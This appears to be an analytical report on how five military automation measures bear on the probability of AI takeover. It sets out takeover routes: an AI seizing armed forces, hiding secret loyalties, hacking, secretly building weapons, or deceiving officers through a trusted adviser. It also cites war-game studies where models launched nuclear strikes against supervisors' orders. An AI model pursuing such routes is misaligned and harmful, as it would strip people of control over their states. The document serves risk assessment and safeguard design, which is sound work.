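# Linking military automation indicators to an estimate of AI takeover risk

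## What is being estimated, and from which measures

Armed forces are giving machines more of the work that soldiers, pilots and mechanics used to do. Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, worry that an AI system could one day turn an automated force against its owners. Analysts can't observe the chance that an AI system would take power this way, so they have to infer it from what they can observe, including roughly how much of a force runs without people.

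The inference is hard because automation is uneven. An air force might fly drones that choose their own targets but still depend on factory workers to build them, mechanics to repair them and officers to authorize each mission. An AI system that seized those drones could keep them flying only until the spare parts ran out. Another force might have robotic factories and depots but a soldier at the controls of every weapon. Both forces are heavily automated, yet an AI system seeking power through either would still need many people to cooperate. No single measure is enough to distinguish such forces from one that an AI system could use without their help.

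### The outcome: AI takeover

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive power over a country or the world against the will of its people, who cannot take it back. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines takeover more narrowly, as AIs seizing effectively all power on Earth, and excludes power gained through trades with humans that the AIs largely honor. The wider definition suits a study of armed forces better because armed forces belong to countries, and a force that could subdue its own country's population may be far too weak to subdue another's.

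An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system can have any level of competence, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a capable one would fake good behavior during training to gain power later.

Much of the literature speaks of "loss of control" instead of takeover, and the two only partly overlap. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the discussion usually concerns takeover by capable, misaligned systems, but they argue that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. They also cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who divides the ways AI could disempower people into three: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over them; incapacitation, where AI systems undermine their power to get what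 they want; and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in settling humanity's future. Armed force belongs most plainly with domination, and a takeover by disenfranchisement might not show up in military measures at all.

An AI-enabled coup is different from an AI takeover because a person or small group seizes the state, with the help of AI systems that obey them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. People carried out that entire coup, but the paper suggests that a misaligned AI agent might one day orchestrate something similar by remote coordination. An AI-enabled coup and an AI takeover differ in whose purpose the force serves, which can't be determined by counting drones and factories. Soldiers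 can refuse an unlawful order, and replacing them with machines removes that obstacle for a general and an AI system alike. The measures below therefore bear on both risks, and a high score is not a sign of takeover alone.

A weapons accident, even a catastrophic one, is not a takeover either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments hand fleets of tens of millions of drones to AI systems and write their "red lines" directly into the software. The rigid rules set off a rapid escalation, although no human or AI in the scenario is trying to seize power.

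Experiments with language models in war games mostly concern this danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers and escalated, sometimes suddenly, which is evidence of poor judgment under simulated pressure. A 2025 study of twelve newer models by Xu and colleagues is harder to classify, because models in the simulations launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. A takeover would involve disobedience of that kind, but launching a strike still falls short of an attempt to seize power.

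The last distinction is between takeover and human extinction. The Redwood Research notes put the chance of literal extinction, given a takeover, at around 25 percent, which means most takeovers would leave survivors. They put expected deaths at about half of living people. Their author calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Extinction may also be harder to bring about than takeover. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, reports that his team found that even launching all 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, although engineered pathogens or potent greenhouse gases might. A force strong enough to conquer a country could therefore be far too weak to cause extinction.

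### The five measures

Each of the five measures is a share, running from none to all.

| Measure | Share that the score records | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Combat output that would remain if no person operated the machines | Less dependence on operators |
| Absence of human control | The part of the force that would keep fighting if the people in authority withheld approval or ordered it to stop | Less dependence on commanders' consent |
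| Production automation | Weapons and munitions output that would remain without human labor | Less dependence on factory workers |
| Sustainment automation | Repair, fuel, power and supply work that would continue without human labor | Less dependence on support crews |
| Integration | The part of the force that one AI system could command through existing data and command links | More reach for one system |

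The measure is named "absence of human control" so that a higher score indicates more risk on all five measures. Analysts more often ask how much control people have, which would reverse the scale.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that current drones are largely remote controlled, though he thinks competition may push militaries to hand control to machines. A remotely piloted drone scores near zero on autonomy, however advanced its airframe, because it does nothing useful without the pilot.

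Human control is separate from autonomy. For example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself, but its crew can switch it off, so it rates high on autonomy and low on absence of control. Systems are harder to rate when people keep the formal right to refuse but no longer have time to use it. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025), the speed of AI-enabled operations is already making human judgment "increasingly peripheral" to conflict. An analyst therefore has to ask what would happen after a refusal, and whether the refusal would come before the weapon fired.

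Measures of production often need to cover suppliers as well as the final assembly line, which is easy to see. Vision of Humanity, a peace-research publication, reports that autonomous combat robots, aircraft and boats share batteries, sensors and actuators with other military robots, and that China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators. The magnet figure measures national dependence rather than labor, but it shows that suppliers matter, because even a drone plant with no workers would stop soon after the magnet makers did.

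Sustainment is the work done between battles, such as when ground crews refuel, rearm and inspect an aircraft after each flight. If its ground crews walked out, a squadron of self-flying aircraft could fight only until it ran out of fuel and ammunition. Some automation that looks like combat power counts as sustainment. Vision of Humanity notes that most military robots will not fight directly but will scout, clear mines or carry supplies. The robots that carry supplies raise the sustainment score without changing the autonomy score.

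People disagree about how soon machines could do all this without human help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that output in every major economic sector would still fall to zero if people stopped working, however many machines the sector has. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she nonetheless expects AI systems that can sustain themselves without people fairly soon, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never come.

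Unlike the other measures, integration concerns connections more than labor. The US military's Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control program, CJADC2, aims to link information and forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and with allies. Fujimoto and Benz describe AI as central to the part that interprets incoming data for commanders, and add that one line of effort would bring in nuclear command and control. RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, so a shared update channel also counts as a command link here. Measurement of CJADC2 lags behind its construction. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress.

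### Measurement, index and probability

Medicine offers a familiar example of the difference between a measurement, an index and a probability. A patient's blood pressure is a measurement. A doctor can use a fixed formula to combine it with age, cholesterol and smoking into a risk score, which is an index. A 12 percent chance of a heart attack within ten years is a probability. Doctors can attach that percentage to the score only because researchers followed thousands of patients and counted the heart attacks.

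The same distinction between measurement, index and probability applies to an armed force. "Sixty percent of its combat output would remain without operators" is a measurement, and an inspector with enough access could show it to be wrong. A composite index combines several such measurements into one number by a fixed rule. Two analysts who apply different rules to the same measurements will get different indices, though neither has made a factual error. A probability concerns an event within a stated period, such as a takeover of a particular country in the next ten years. Analysts can test such probabilities by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

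An index of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of takeover, and a force whose index has doubled has not necessarily doubled its risk. Index and probability are easy to confuse because both are often given on a scale from 0 to 100. No AI system has taken over a country, so nobody can count how often forces with a given score ended up under AI rule. Converting the index to a probability therefore has to rest on argument and judgment.

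### The four factors

For a takeover through armed force to happen within some period, four things have to be true: a sufficiently capable AI system exists, it has an aim that leads it to seek power, it gets access to force, and it succeeds once it tries. The probability of the whole is a product, in which each factor assumes that those before it hold:

P(takeover) = P(capable system) × P(power-seeking aim, given capability) × P(access to force, given both) × P(success, given all three)

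The military measures bear mainly on the last two factors, access and success. Integration and absence of human control matter most for access. Autonomy, production automation and sustainment automation matter more for success, because a system that has seized a force must also keep it running against resistance. This split is rough. Absence of human control also matters for success, because people who can still halt the force can defeat an attempt already under way. How much production matters depends on the route, meaning the sequence of steps by which the AI system takes power, because a seizure that is over in three days needs no new weapons.

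Because the estimate is a product, there is also a limit to how far military data can raise it. If, for illustration, each of the four factors is one half, the probability of takeover is one sixteenth, or about 6 percent. If complete automation made both access and success certain, the probability would rise only to 25 percent, because the first two factors would still be one half. Cotra's post ends by describing a future in which every country relies on an entirely automated military and AI systems could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to." In the formula, this corresponds to setting access and success close to one and leaving the aim open.

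Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, divide the problem similarly. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control once a catalyst appears. Affordances are a system's opportunities to affect the world, and permissions are its authorizations to use them. This distinction makes the idea of access more precise, since a system may have a data link to a drone fleet but no authority to order a strike. The catalyst can be misalignment or a malfunction, but only misalignment corresponds to the aim in the formula. Stix and colleagues focus on a system's surroundings because researchers still understand capabilities and inclinations poorly. The same reasoning favors military measures, which cover the part of the problem that outsiders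 can inspect.

Vermeer's list of what an AI system would need to cause extinction includes an objective, control of key physical systems and the ability to carry on without humans, all of which have a counterpart above. It also includes the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough, which the five measures don't cover. A persuasive system could use human helpers to make up for a force's lack of automation, so low military scores are less reassuring than they look.

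### What already exists

There appears to be no published instrument that ties measures of this kind to a probability of AI takeover. The nearest is probably the *AI Safety Clock* from IMD, a Swiss business school. It expresses the danger of uncontrolled AI as minutes to midnight, based on AI's sophistication, its autonomy, its "execution" (the ability to act in the physical world, including through weapons) and regulation. The first reading was 29 minutes. In March IMD (2026) moved the clock to 18, citing AI in military systems among its reasons. The clock is an index of AI in general, not of any particular force, and IMD says it is not a prediction. The IMD page also collects probabilities from prominent figures, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years without strict regulation, but these are not tied to indicators, and IMD dismisses most such predictions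 as subjective opinion.

Work on other indicators does not close the gap. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 set of seven indicators, including scheming, deception and unauthorized resource acquisition, but these concern the behavior of AI systems and so bear mainly on the aim. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI applications. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* comes closer to the military question. It gives a median forecast of late 2034 for when it would be better to fire all the humans than to go back to 2020 AI, across everything needed to maintain and improve AI systems and to win wars, including manufacturing and logistics. That milestone includes much of what the five measures cover, but the forecast is for a capability, which a takeover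 may or may not follow.

Linking military automation indicators to an estimate of AI takeover risk requires borrowing from several fields. Statistics has rules for combining unlike measures into an index. Reliability engineering, the study of how systems fail, has ways to find the component on which the rest depend. Conflict forecasters have experience turning indicators into probabilities of rare events. Writing on AI risk provides accounts of how a takeover might proceed.

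## Routes by which automated force could lead to a takeover

A low score on production automation is reassuring only if an AI system would have to do without human workers. Suppose a country's ammunition plants would stop within a day if their workers stayed home. An AI system that meant to rule without people would have to solve that problem before it acted, but one that could frighten the workers into coming in could keep the plants running.

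Analysts need to write down the routes to takeover before they measure anything. Otherwise, they can't tell which scores matter, and the scores that are easiest to collect will probably get the most attention.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine whether wars other than those between great powers make catastrophes more likely. For each kind of catastrophe, they draw a causal model, break it into factors that multiply together, and only then judge the factors. The expected harm from terrorism, for example, is the rate of attempts times the success rate times the severity. For loss of control over AI, however, they stop at the causal model, because they think even rough numbers would give false precision. They say a war could contribute by rushing AI systems into use, giving them wider powers where officials are scarce, and making failures harder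 to notice and stop. An analyst of military automation can likewise describe a route to takeover long before anyone can put a probability on it.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume systems that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. How a country had automated its army would hardly matter against such a system. A less powerful system would have to weigh whether an attempt is worthwhile, and the state of the available forces would affect that decision. Each of the four routes below assumes a different level of AI capability.

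### Route 1: seizing a force and keeping people at work

The first route begins when an AI system gains command of part of a country's armed forces. It cuts off the officers who could countermand it, then uses the automated weapons it commands, or the threat of them, to stop the government and the rest of the forces from resisting. It then orders factory workers, mechanics and power-station staff to carry on as before, and they comply because refusing is dangerous. The AI system now rules the country but depends on its workforce, as an occupying army does.

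Gaining command is the hardest step to picture, and the most detailed account of it concerns human plotters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April of that year, describes four paths by which a small group, or even one person, could seize a state using military AI. One is to build a new force in secret. In the other three, the plotters take over machines that the armed forces already use:

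- **Flawed command structure.** The machines obey one person, typically the head of state, even when the orders are illegal. This could come about quite openly, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and a crisis can rush machines into service.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, trains AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve their owners. Those systems help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until it reaches the weapons.
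- **Hacking.** An attacker with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else takes control of some machines and disables others. Breaking into many systems at once sounds implausible, but if one company's AI designed most of them in a hurry, they may share the same flaws.

An AI system could take each of these paths on its own behalf. If it relayed a head of state's orders, it could issue orders in his name. A system secretly loyal to its own aims would be a misaligned system that hides its misalignment. An AI system could also hack without anyone asking it to.

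A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Davidson considers a president who wrongly believes that the AI in his robot army is loyal to him. The president's coup would lay the groundwork for one by the AI system. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can scheme unaided. His reason is that a company could use a million AI systems to hide a loyalty, while a scheming system would have to work out alone how to pass tests it had never seen. If he is right, countries may face coups by people using secretly loyal AI before they face takeovers by AI.

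Davidson also gives a reason to doubt that command would come so easily. He expects hundreds of specialized AI systems, rather than one general-purpose model, to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff reviewing the designs. He thinks it might be really hard for one system to keep all of that under its hidden control, so a highly autonomous force can still be too fragmented for any one system to command.

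This route requires autonomy, because human operators could refuse to fight for an AI system. It also requires absence of human control, because otherwise commanders could halt the machines, and integration, for the reason Davidson gives. Some of Forethought's proposed safeguards would directly lower the scores for these indicators. A hard-coded remote off-switch that works whatever the AI software does would lower the score for absence of human control. Splitting command of autonomous weapons among many officers would lower the score for integration.

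Production and sustainment automation can both be near zero on this route because people do that work, but depending on those people is also the route's weakness. On AXRP, Davidson describes a military junta in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government after dissatisfaction spread through society, because the country could not function well without the cooperation of people outside the army. An AI ruler that relied on human workers would face slowdowns, sabotage and strikes, and would have a strong reason to replace them.

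### Route 2: seizing a force and doing without people

The second route starts with the same seizure, but the AI system then runs the factories, depots and power supply with machines, so a general strike has no effect. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could have changed the outcome in a case like Ghana's, because the rulers could have replaced the groups that refused to cooperate. Forethought adds that the new rulers could replace even their own supporters.

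This route can work from the first day only if all five scores are high. If production or sustainment lags, the AI system must keep people at work until it has built the missing machines, and until then those workers can still bring it down. The time it would need depends on how close it is to self-sufficiency, the ability to maintain itself without human labor.

Sustainment automation may also make a takeover harder to reverse. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that after a large attack by hijacked robots, there might be too few people trained to repair the damage, because robots would have taken over much of that work. The same shortage would exist after a takeover. People who no longer knew how to run the power grid would struggle to retake their country, even if the machines began to fail.

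### Route 3: building a new force

In the third route, the AI system builds its own weapons instead of taking over the existing armed forces. It gains control of automated industry, perhaps under cover of an ordinary business, and designs weapons that this industry can make. It then produces them too quickly or too quietly for the state to react in time, and attacks.

The remaining path in the Forethought study is a secret build-out. Raising an army today is slow and conspicuous because it takes many people, any of whom might talk. If AI systems did both the design and the manufacturing, nobody would need to know. In the study's illustration, a company automates its own research and then its physical work, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. The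 same scenario would become an AI takeover if the AI systems running the factories gave the order themselves.

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes a smaller version in which automated factories, set up as part of a military research project, quickly produce very powerful weapons. He says this version depends much more on what extremely capable AI could invent, since the physical base is small.

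This route would be no harder if the country's own army scored zero on autonomy, absence of human control and integration, because whoever builds the new weapons decides how autonomous they are and whose orders they follow. The route does require production and sustainment without people, and the production measure has to cover more than the arms industry. Forethought argues that oversight of factories should depend on what the machinery could make rather than on what it is for. By that reasoning, a plant that makes delivery drones should be counted if it could switch to weapons quickly and discreetly.

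Existing civilian machines pose a related problem. Vermeer and colleagues say that drones, self-driving vehicles and other mobile robots far outnumber the US federal workforce, civilian and military, and they think a hostile state or a rogue AI system could exploit a flaw common to many of these machines. In their example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach endangers a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. That would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, because wrecking a port is much easier than governing a country. Still, an AI system trying to seize power could use hijacked civilian robots alongside military ones, and an analyst who counted only military equipment would miss the civilian robots.

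### Route 4: winning without automated force

An AI system might also take power without commanding any machines. It would first acquire money and influence, then persuade, hire or deceive people into acting for it, and they might not know whom they were working for. Those people would put it in a position from which nobody could remove it. It might also use pathogens as a threat or a weapon.

A coup does not require automated force. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which relied on people. In one of its scenarios for a coup using AI, most of a country's military officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A few conspirators hack it, and it tells all the officers at the same time that a coup has broad support and has already happened. The government falls with hardly any resistance. An AI adviser with aims of its own could give the same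 advice without being hacked.

Some evidence suggests that AI can be persuasive. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson recalls an experiment on a Reddit forum in which AI-written comments, tailored to the person they addressed, ranked close to the top percentile for persuasiveness. Filan adds that the University of Zurich researchers will probably never publish the results, because the forum forbids AI systems from posing as people. Persuading a general to betray his government is much harder than changing a stranger's opinion on a forum devoted to changing opinions. But a country whose armed forces score zero on all five measures is still exposed to this route, so those scores cannot bring an estimate of its takeover risk down to zero.

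### How much force is enough

Forethought argues that a military doesn't have to be fully automated for AI to pose a significant coup risk, which matters a great deal for the two seizure routes. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. The study cites three cases, with figures from Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba in February 1964 (misdated to 1963 in the study). In Dahomey (now Benin), 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and in Ghana, ten carried out the 1981 coup.

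On AXRP, Davidson used a thesis from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few people can carry out a coup. Soldiers don't want to fight their compatriots, and in a crisis they want to be on the winning side, so a plotter has to convince each of them that the others have already accepted the coup. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Sometimes they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority can win this way even if most of the army would have preferred the old government.

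The same logic might apply to machines. Davidson thinks that if 10 percent of a robot army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would be enough for a coup. The figure is only an illustration. Robots that stand down when their orders conflict would help whoever moved first in a coup, even though many people would regard that design as the safe one.

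The historical cases support the claim less firmly than the numbers make it seem, because they are extreme examples picked from successful coups. A list of failures would look different. In 2023, for example, Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow with thousands of mercenaries and gave up on the way. None of the three coups took place in a great power or an established democracy, and Forethought itself notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. In Gabon, 150 soldiers arrested President M'ba, but they held power for only about two days before a stronger French force put him back in office.

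### How far coups by people carry over to AI

An AI system would have some advantages over a human plotter. It could forge the signals that make a coup look inevitable and send them to every officer at the same moment. If the rest of the army were also automated, the AI system could switch those units off instead of having to persuade them.

The comparison between a coup and an AI takeover is weakest for bystanders. Soldiers stay in their barracks during a coup partly because they expect the result to be tolerable. The plotters in Gabon went on the radio to ask for calm and to promise that foreign policy would not change. An AI system that openly declared itself ruler could make the same promise, but few people would have reason to believe it, and soldiers who otherwise disagreed might unite against it. It could avoid this by hiding behind a human leader, and the takeover would then look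 like an ordinary coup until it was too late to reverse.

A coup also ends sooner than a takeover. Its leaders remove a few people at the top and inherit a working state, whose officials mostly carry on. By definition, people cannot undo a takeover, so the AI system has to hold the country against strikes, mutinies and foreign armies for as long as anyone resists. Figures such as 10, 60 and 150 soldiers therefore give some indication of how little force is needed to seize power, but almost none of how much is needed to keep it.

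### Extinction needs more than takeover

In 2025, RAND researchers examined a more extreme question, whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer, who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains in Scientific American that they set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all. The team asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

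The RAND team expected nuclear war to leave survivors. They also examined engineered pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet with potent greenhouse gases, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions on both. The team couldn't say whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Only the greenhouse gases struck them as a "true extinction threat" that might disprove the hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute in that scenario.

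The team concluded that, in all three scenarios, an AI system could cause extinction only if it had four things, which Vermeer lists in Scientific American: extinction as its goal, control of the key physical systems, independence from human upkeep, and enough skill at persuasion and concealment. Overall, the team found that extinction is not plausible unless someone or something intends it, and that even then the obstacles are considerable. Vermeer does think that someone could create an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

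A takeover requires less than extinction does, because an AI system seeking power could keep people at work and would not need to survive without them. It would also have a reason to keep them alive. The RAND team observed that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory similarly argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That was roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace. Loss of control would therefore come before extinction and require much less than RAND's scenarios did.

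The Observatory is right about the order of events, and RAND's result is not evidence that a takeover would be difficult. The Rotterdam death toll is less persuasive, because on its own it is a poor guide to how much force the surrender took. The Dutch surrendered because German forces were already fighting their way through the country and could have bombed other cities next. An AI system seeking a similar surrender would need an army, or would need to convincingly fake having one.

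### The routes against the five measures

In the table below, "yes" means that the route fails if the score is close to zero. The route may still work with a score well below 100 percent, since a fraction of a force may be enough for a seizure. Each measure matters on exactly two routes, so the measures can't be ranked by Kempkey and colleagues' rule of giving priority to factors that recur on several pathways. For the route that builds a new force, the production and sustainment scores have to cover civilian industry as well as the military's own.

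| Route | Autonomy | Absence of human control | Production automation | Sustainment automation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seize a force and keep people at work | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2. Seize a force and do without people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Build a new force with automated industry | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Win without automated force | No | No | No | No | No |

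## Putting the five measures on comparable scales

An analyst can read the table of routes with only a rough idea of whether each score is close to zero, but needs actual numbers to compare two forces. In the raw data, armed forces describe the autonomy of their weapons in ordered levels, upkeep in hours of labor, and integration in numbers of linked systems. The analyst has to convert these to one scale before combining them.

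### Levels, hours and counts

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator does, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains the three categories. With a human "in the loop," a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop," it picks targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop," it picks and engages targets without further intervention. An analyst might number these levels 1, 2 and 3.

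The level numbers only show order. At level 2 the operator no longer chooses the target, and at level 3 the operator also can't halt the attack. No unit measures both losses, so the steps between levels can't be compared in size. Any three rising numbers would label the levels equally well, but an average depends on which numbers are used. Suppose one force has a weapon at level 1 and a weapon at level 3, and another has two weapons at level 2. If the levels are labeled 1, 2 and 3, both forces average 2. If they are labeled 1, 2 and 4, the first force averages 2.5 and the second still averages 2.

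| Labels for the three levels | Average, one lowest and one highest | Average, two in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 9 |

The forces tie under the labels 1, 2, 3, and each scores higher under one of the other sets of labels, although no weapon has changed. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal.

Even assigning a weapon a level of autonomy can be hard. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is no longer clear that a person selected the targets, and the weapon may have moved to a higher level during its flight.

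Hours of labor are easier to compare because they are on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. If new tools cut the work mechanics do per flight hour from 20 hours to 10, maintenance takes half as much labor. But the aircraft still can't fly without those 10 hours, so the force may depend on its mechanics as much as before. Hours also fall as automation rises, whereas an index of automation should rise with it. And their size depends on the unit. If an analyst added hours to levels and then switched from hours to minutes, the labor term would become 60 times larger even though nothing about the force had changed.

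A count of linked systems is on a ratio scale too, but it has no denominator. Four hundred linked systems could be nearly all of a small force or a tiny part of a large one. A fuel truck also counts the same as a missile battery.

Index builders often handle mismatched units by rescaling each measure so that the lowest country in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 1. This gives all the measures the same range, but the same score still means different things on different measures. Even if every force in the sample would collapse without its mechanics, the one that needs the fewest scores 1 on sustainment. A force's score can also fall because another country bought new equipment.

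### The removal test

A better common unit is the share of an activity's output that would remain if the people in it stopped working. Ajeya Cotra uses this removal test on the blog Planned Obsolescence to define milestones for AI. For example, she counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a score above 0.75. She calls the threshold pretty arbitrary, but the remaining share has a definite value for any activity whose output can be counted.

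In a 2026 post, Cotra defines three points in the automation of a sector. The sector reaches adequacy when machines can first produce anything in it without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, because a computer now plays better without a human partner.

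Adequacy corresponds to any score above zero. Supremacy corresponds to a score above 1, so a share cannot record it. Parity has no fixed score, because the loss from removing people and the loss from removing AI systems need not add up to 100 percent. A depot that would keep 30 percent of its output without people and 20 percent without AI systems has passed parity with a score of only 0.3. A depot that would keep 60 percent without people and 70 percent without AI systems has not reached parity, even though its score is 0.6.

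Cotra illustrates the difference between the two losses with farming. She thinks yields would probably drop by well over 90 percent if farmers gave up their machines. Yet farming has not reached adequacy, because the tractors would not run without farmers. Likewise, a military that could not fight without drones may still need people to make them work.

Four of the five measures already have this form. In three of them, the operators, factory workers or support crews leave, and in the fourth, the people in authority withhold their consent. Integration needs a different question because no group leaves. The analyst instead asks how much of the force would receive and carry out orders from a single AI system at the best-connected point in the network. The answer is still a share of the same force, provided that the analyst counts each weapon by the combat output it normally supplies, so that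 a missile battery counts for more than a fuel truck.

Each test removes one group and leaves everyone else at work. An autonomy score of 0.9 means that 90 percent of combat output would remain if the operators were removed while the mechanics and factory workers kept working. The score doesn't measure how much would remain if all three groups stopped working at once. Cotra has a separate milestone for that, self-sufficient AI, which she describes in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence.

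That post also explains why the test has to cover the automation people have installed as well as what AI could do in principle. An AI system might be capable of running power plants through robots while people still do the work. If those people vanished, the AI system might struggle to build and deploy the robots in time. For the same reason, a depot staffed by human mechanics scores low on sustainment even if an AI system could direct robots to do every job there.

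Nobody is likely to run the test in full. Cotra doubts that anyone will notice when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely manage it. Armed forces have even less reason to remove all their mechanics. Analysts can learn something from the partial removals that armed forces do experience, such as strikes, epidemics and exercises in which crews stay away from a base. Extrapolating from these to full removal is risky, because a depot that works normally with a fifth of its staff absent may be relying on the rest to cover for them, and could stop if everyone left.

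### One manual step in ten

Suppose a plant makes artillery shells in ten steps. Machines do nine of them, and a worker does the tenth, lifting each casing from one conveyor onto the next. The plant is 90 percent automated by a count of tasks, but it can't produce any shells without workers. It therefore scores 0 for production automation, the same as a plant where people do all ten steps by hand.

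The score depends on how the work is arranged. If the plant had ten separate production lines of equal size, nine fully automated and one manual, machines would again do 90 percent of the tasks, but the plant would keep 90 percent of its output without people. An analyst who knows only that machines do 90 percent of the tasks can't tell whether the score is 0, 0.9 or something in between.

Mixed arrangements of this kind are common in industry. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee says a simple robot can often do 90 percent of a task cheaply if a person sets a box of parts next to it, which makes it uneconomical to build a robot that could also fetch the box. He adds that the remaining human work is scattered across the economy. If a product needs material from a mine in Chile, for instance, someone has to be at that mine to do what the machines can't.

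Cotra is more optimistic about machines that can improvise. She expects that, within ten years, AI systems with general-purpose robots may be able to take on a task they have never done, do it badly at first and improve by trial and error. In the shell plant, that might mean reassigning a robot arm from another step to the conveyor. Output would then fall to 5 percent instead of zero, and the plant would have reached adequacy. How far machines could improvise depends on the AI capability assumed, so an analyst should state that assumption along with the score.

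Under the removal test, a score can stay at 0 for years and then jump to 1. The shell plant's score stays at 0 until it automates the last of its ten steps, so a tracker that recorded only scores would miss its progress through the first nine. The share of tasks that machines perform is a poor substitute for the score, but it is worth recording alongside it as an early sign that the score may change.

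### How long the force has to run

Most activities can continue for a while after people stop working. If the shell plant's conveyor holds three days' worth of casings that workers have already moved across, the later steps can run at full speed for three days. The plant then scores 1 over a single day, 0.1 over 30 days because it produces for only three of them, and less than 0.01 over a year. All three scores are correct, so a score means very little without a stated period.

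Autonomy is equally sensitive to the period measured. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that loiters in the air and dives at radars, has been in service since the late 1980s (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*). It needs no operator to finish its attack after launch, so it would score 1 over a single flight. Over a month, somebody has to prepare and launch each new drone. If only people can do that, nearly all of the Harpy's combat output would be lost without them.

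The right period depends on the route, since a quick seizure requires less of a force than holding a country does. Without upkeep, a whole force lasts only as long as its weakest part. To compare scores, all five only need to refer to the same period, and the scores for the three invented forces below all assume 30 days.

### Hard cases

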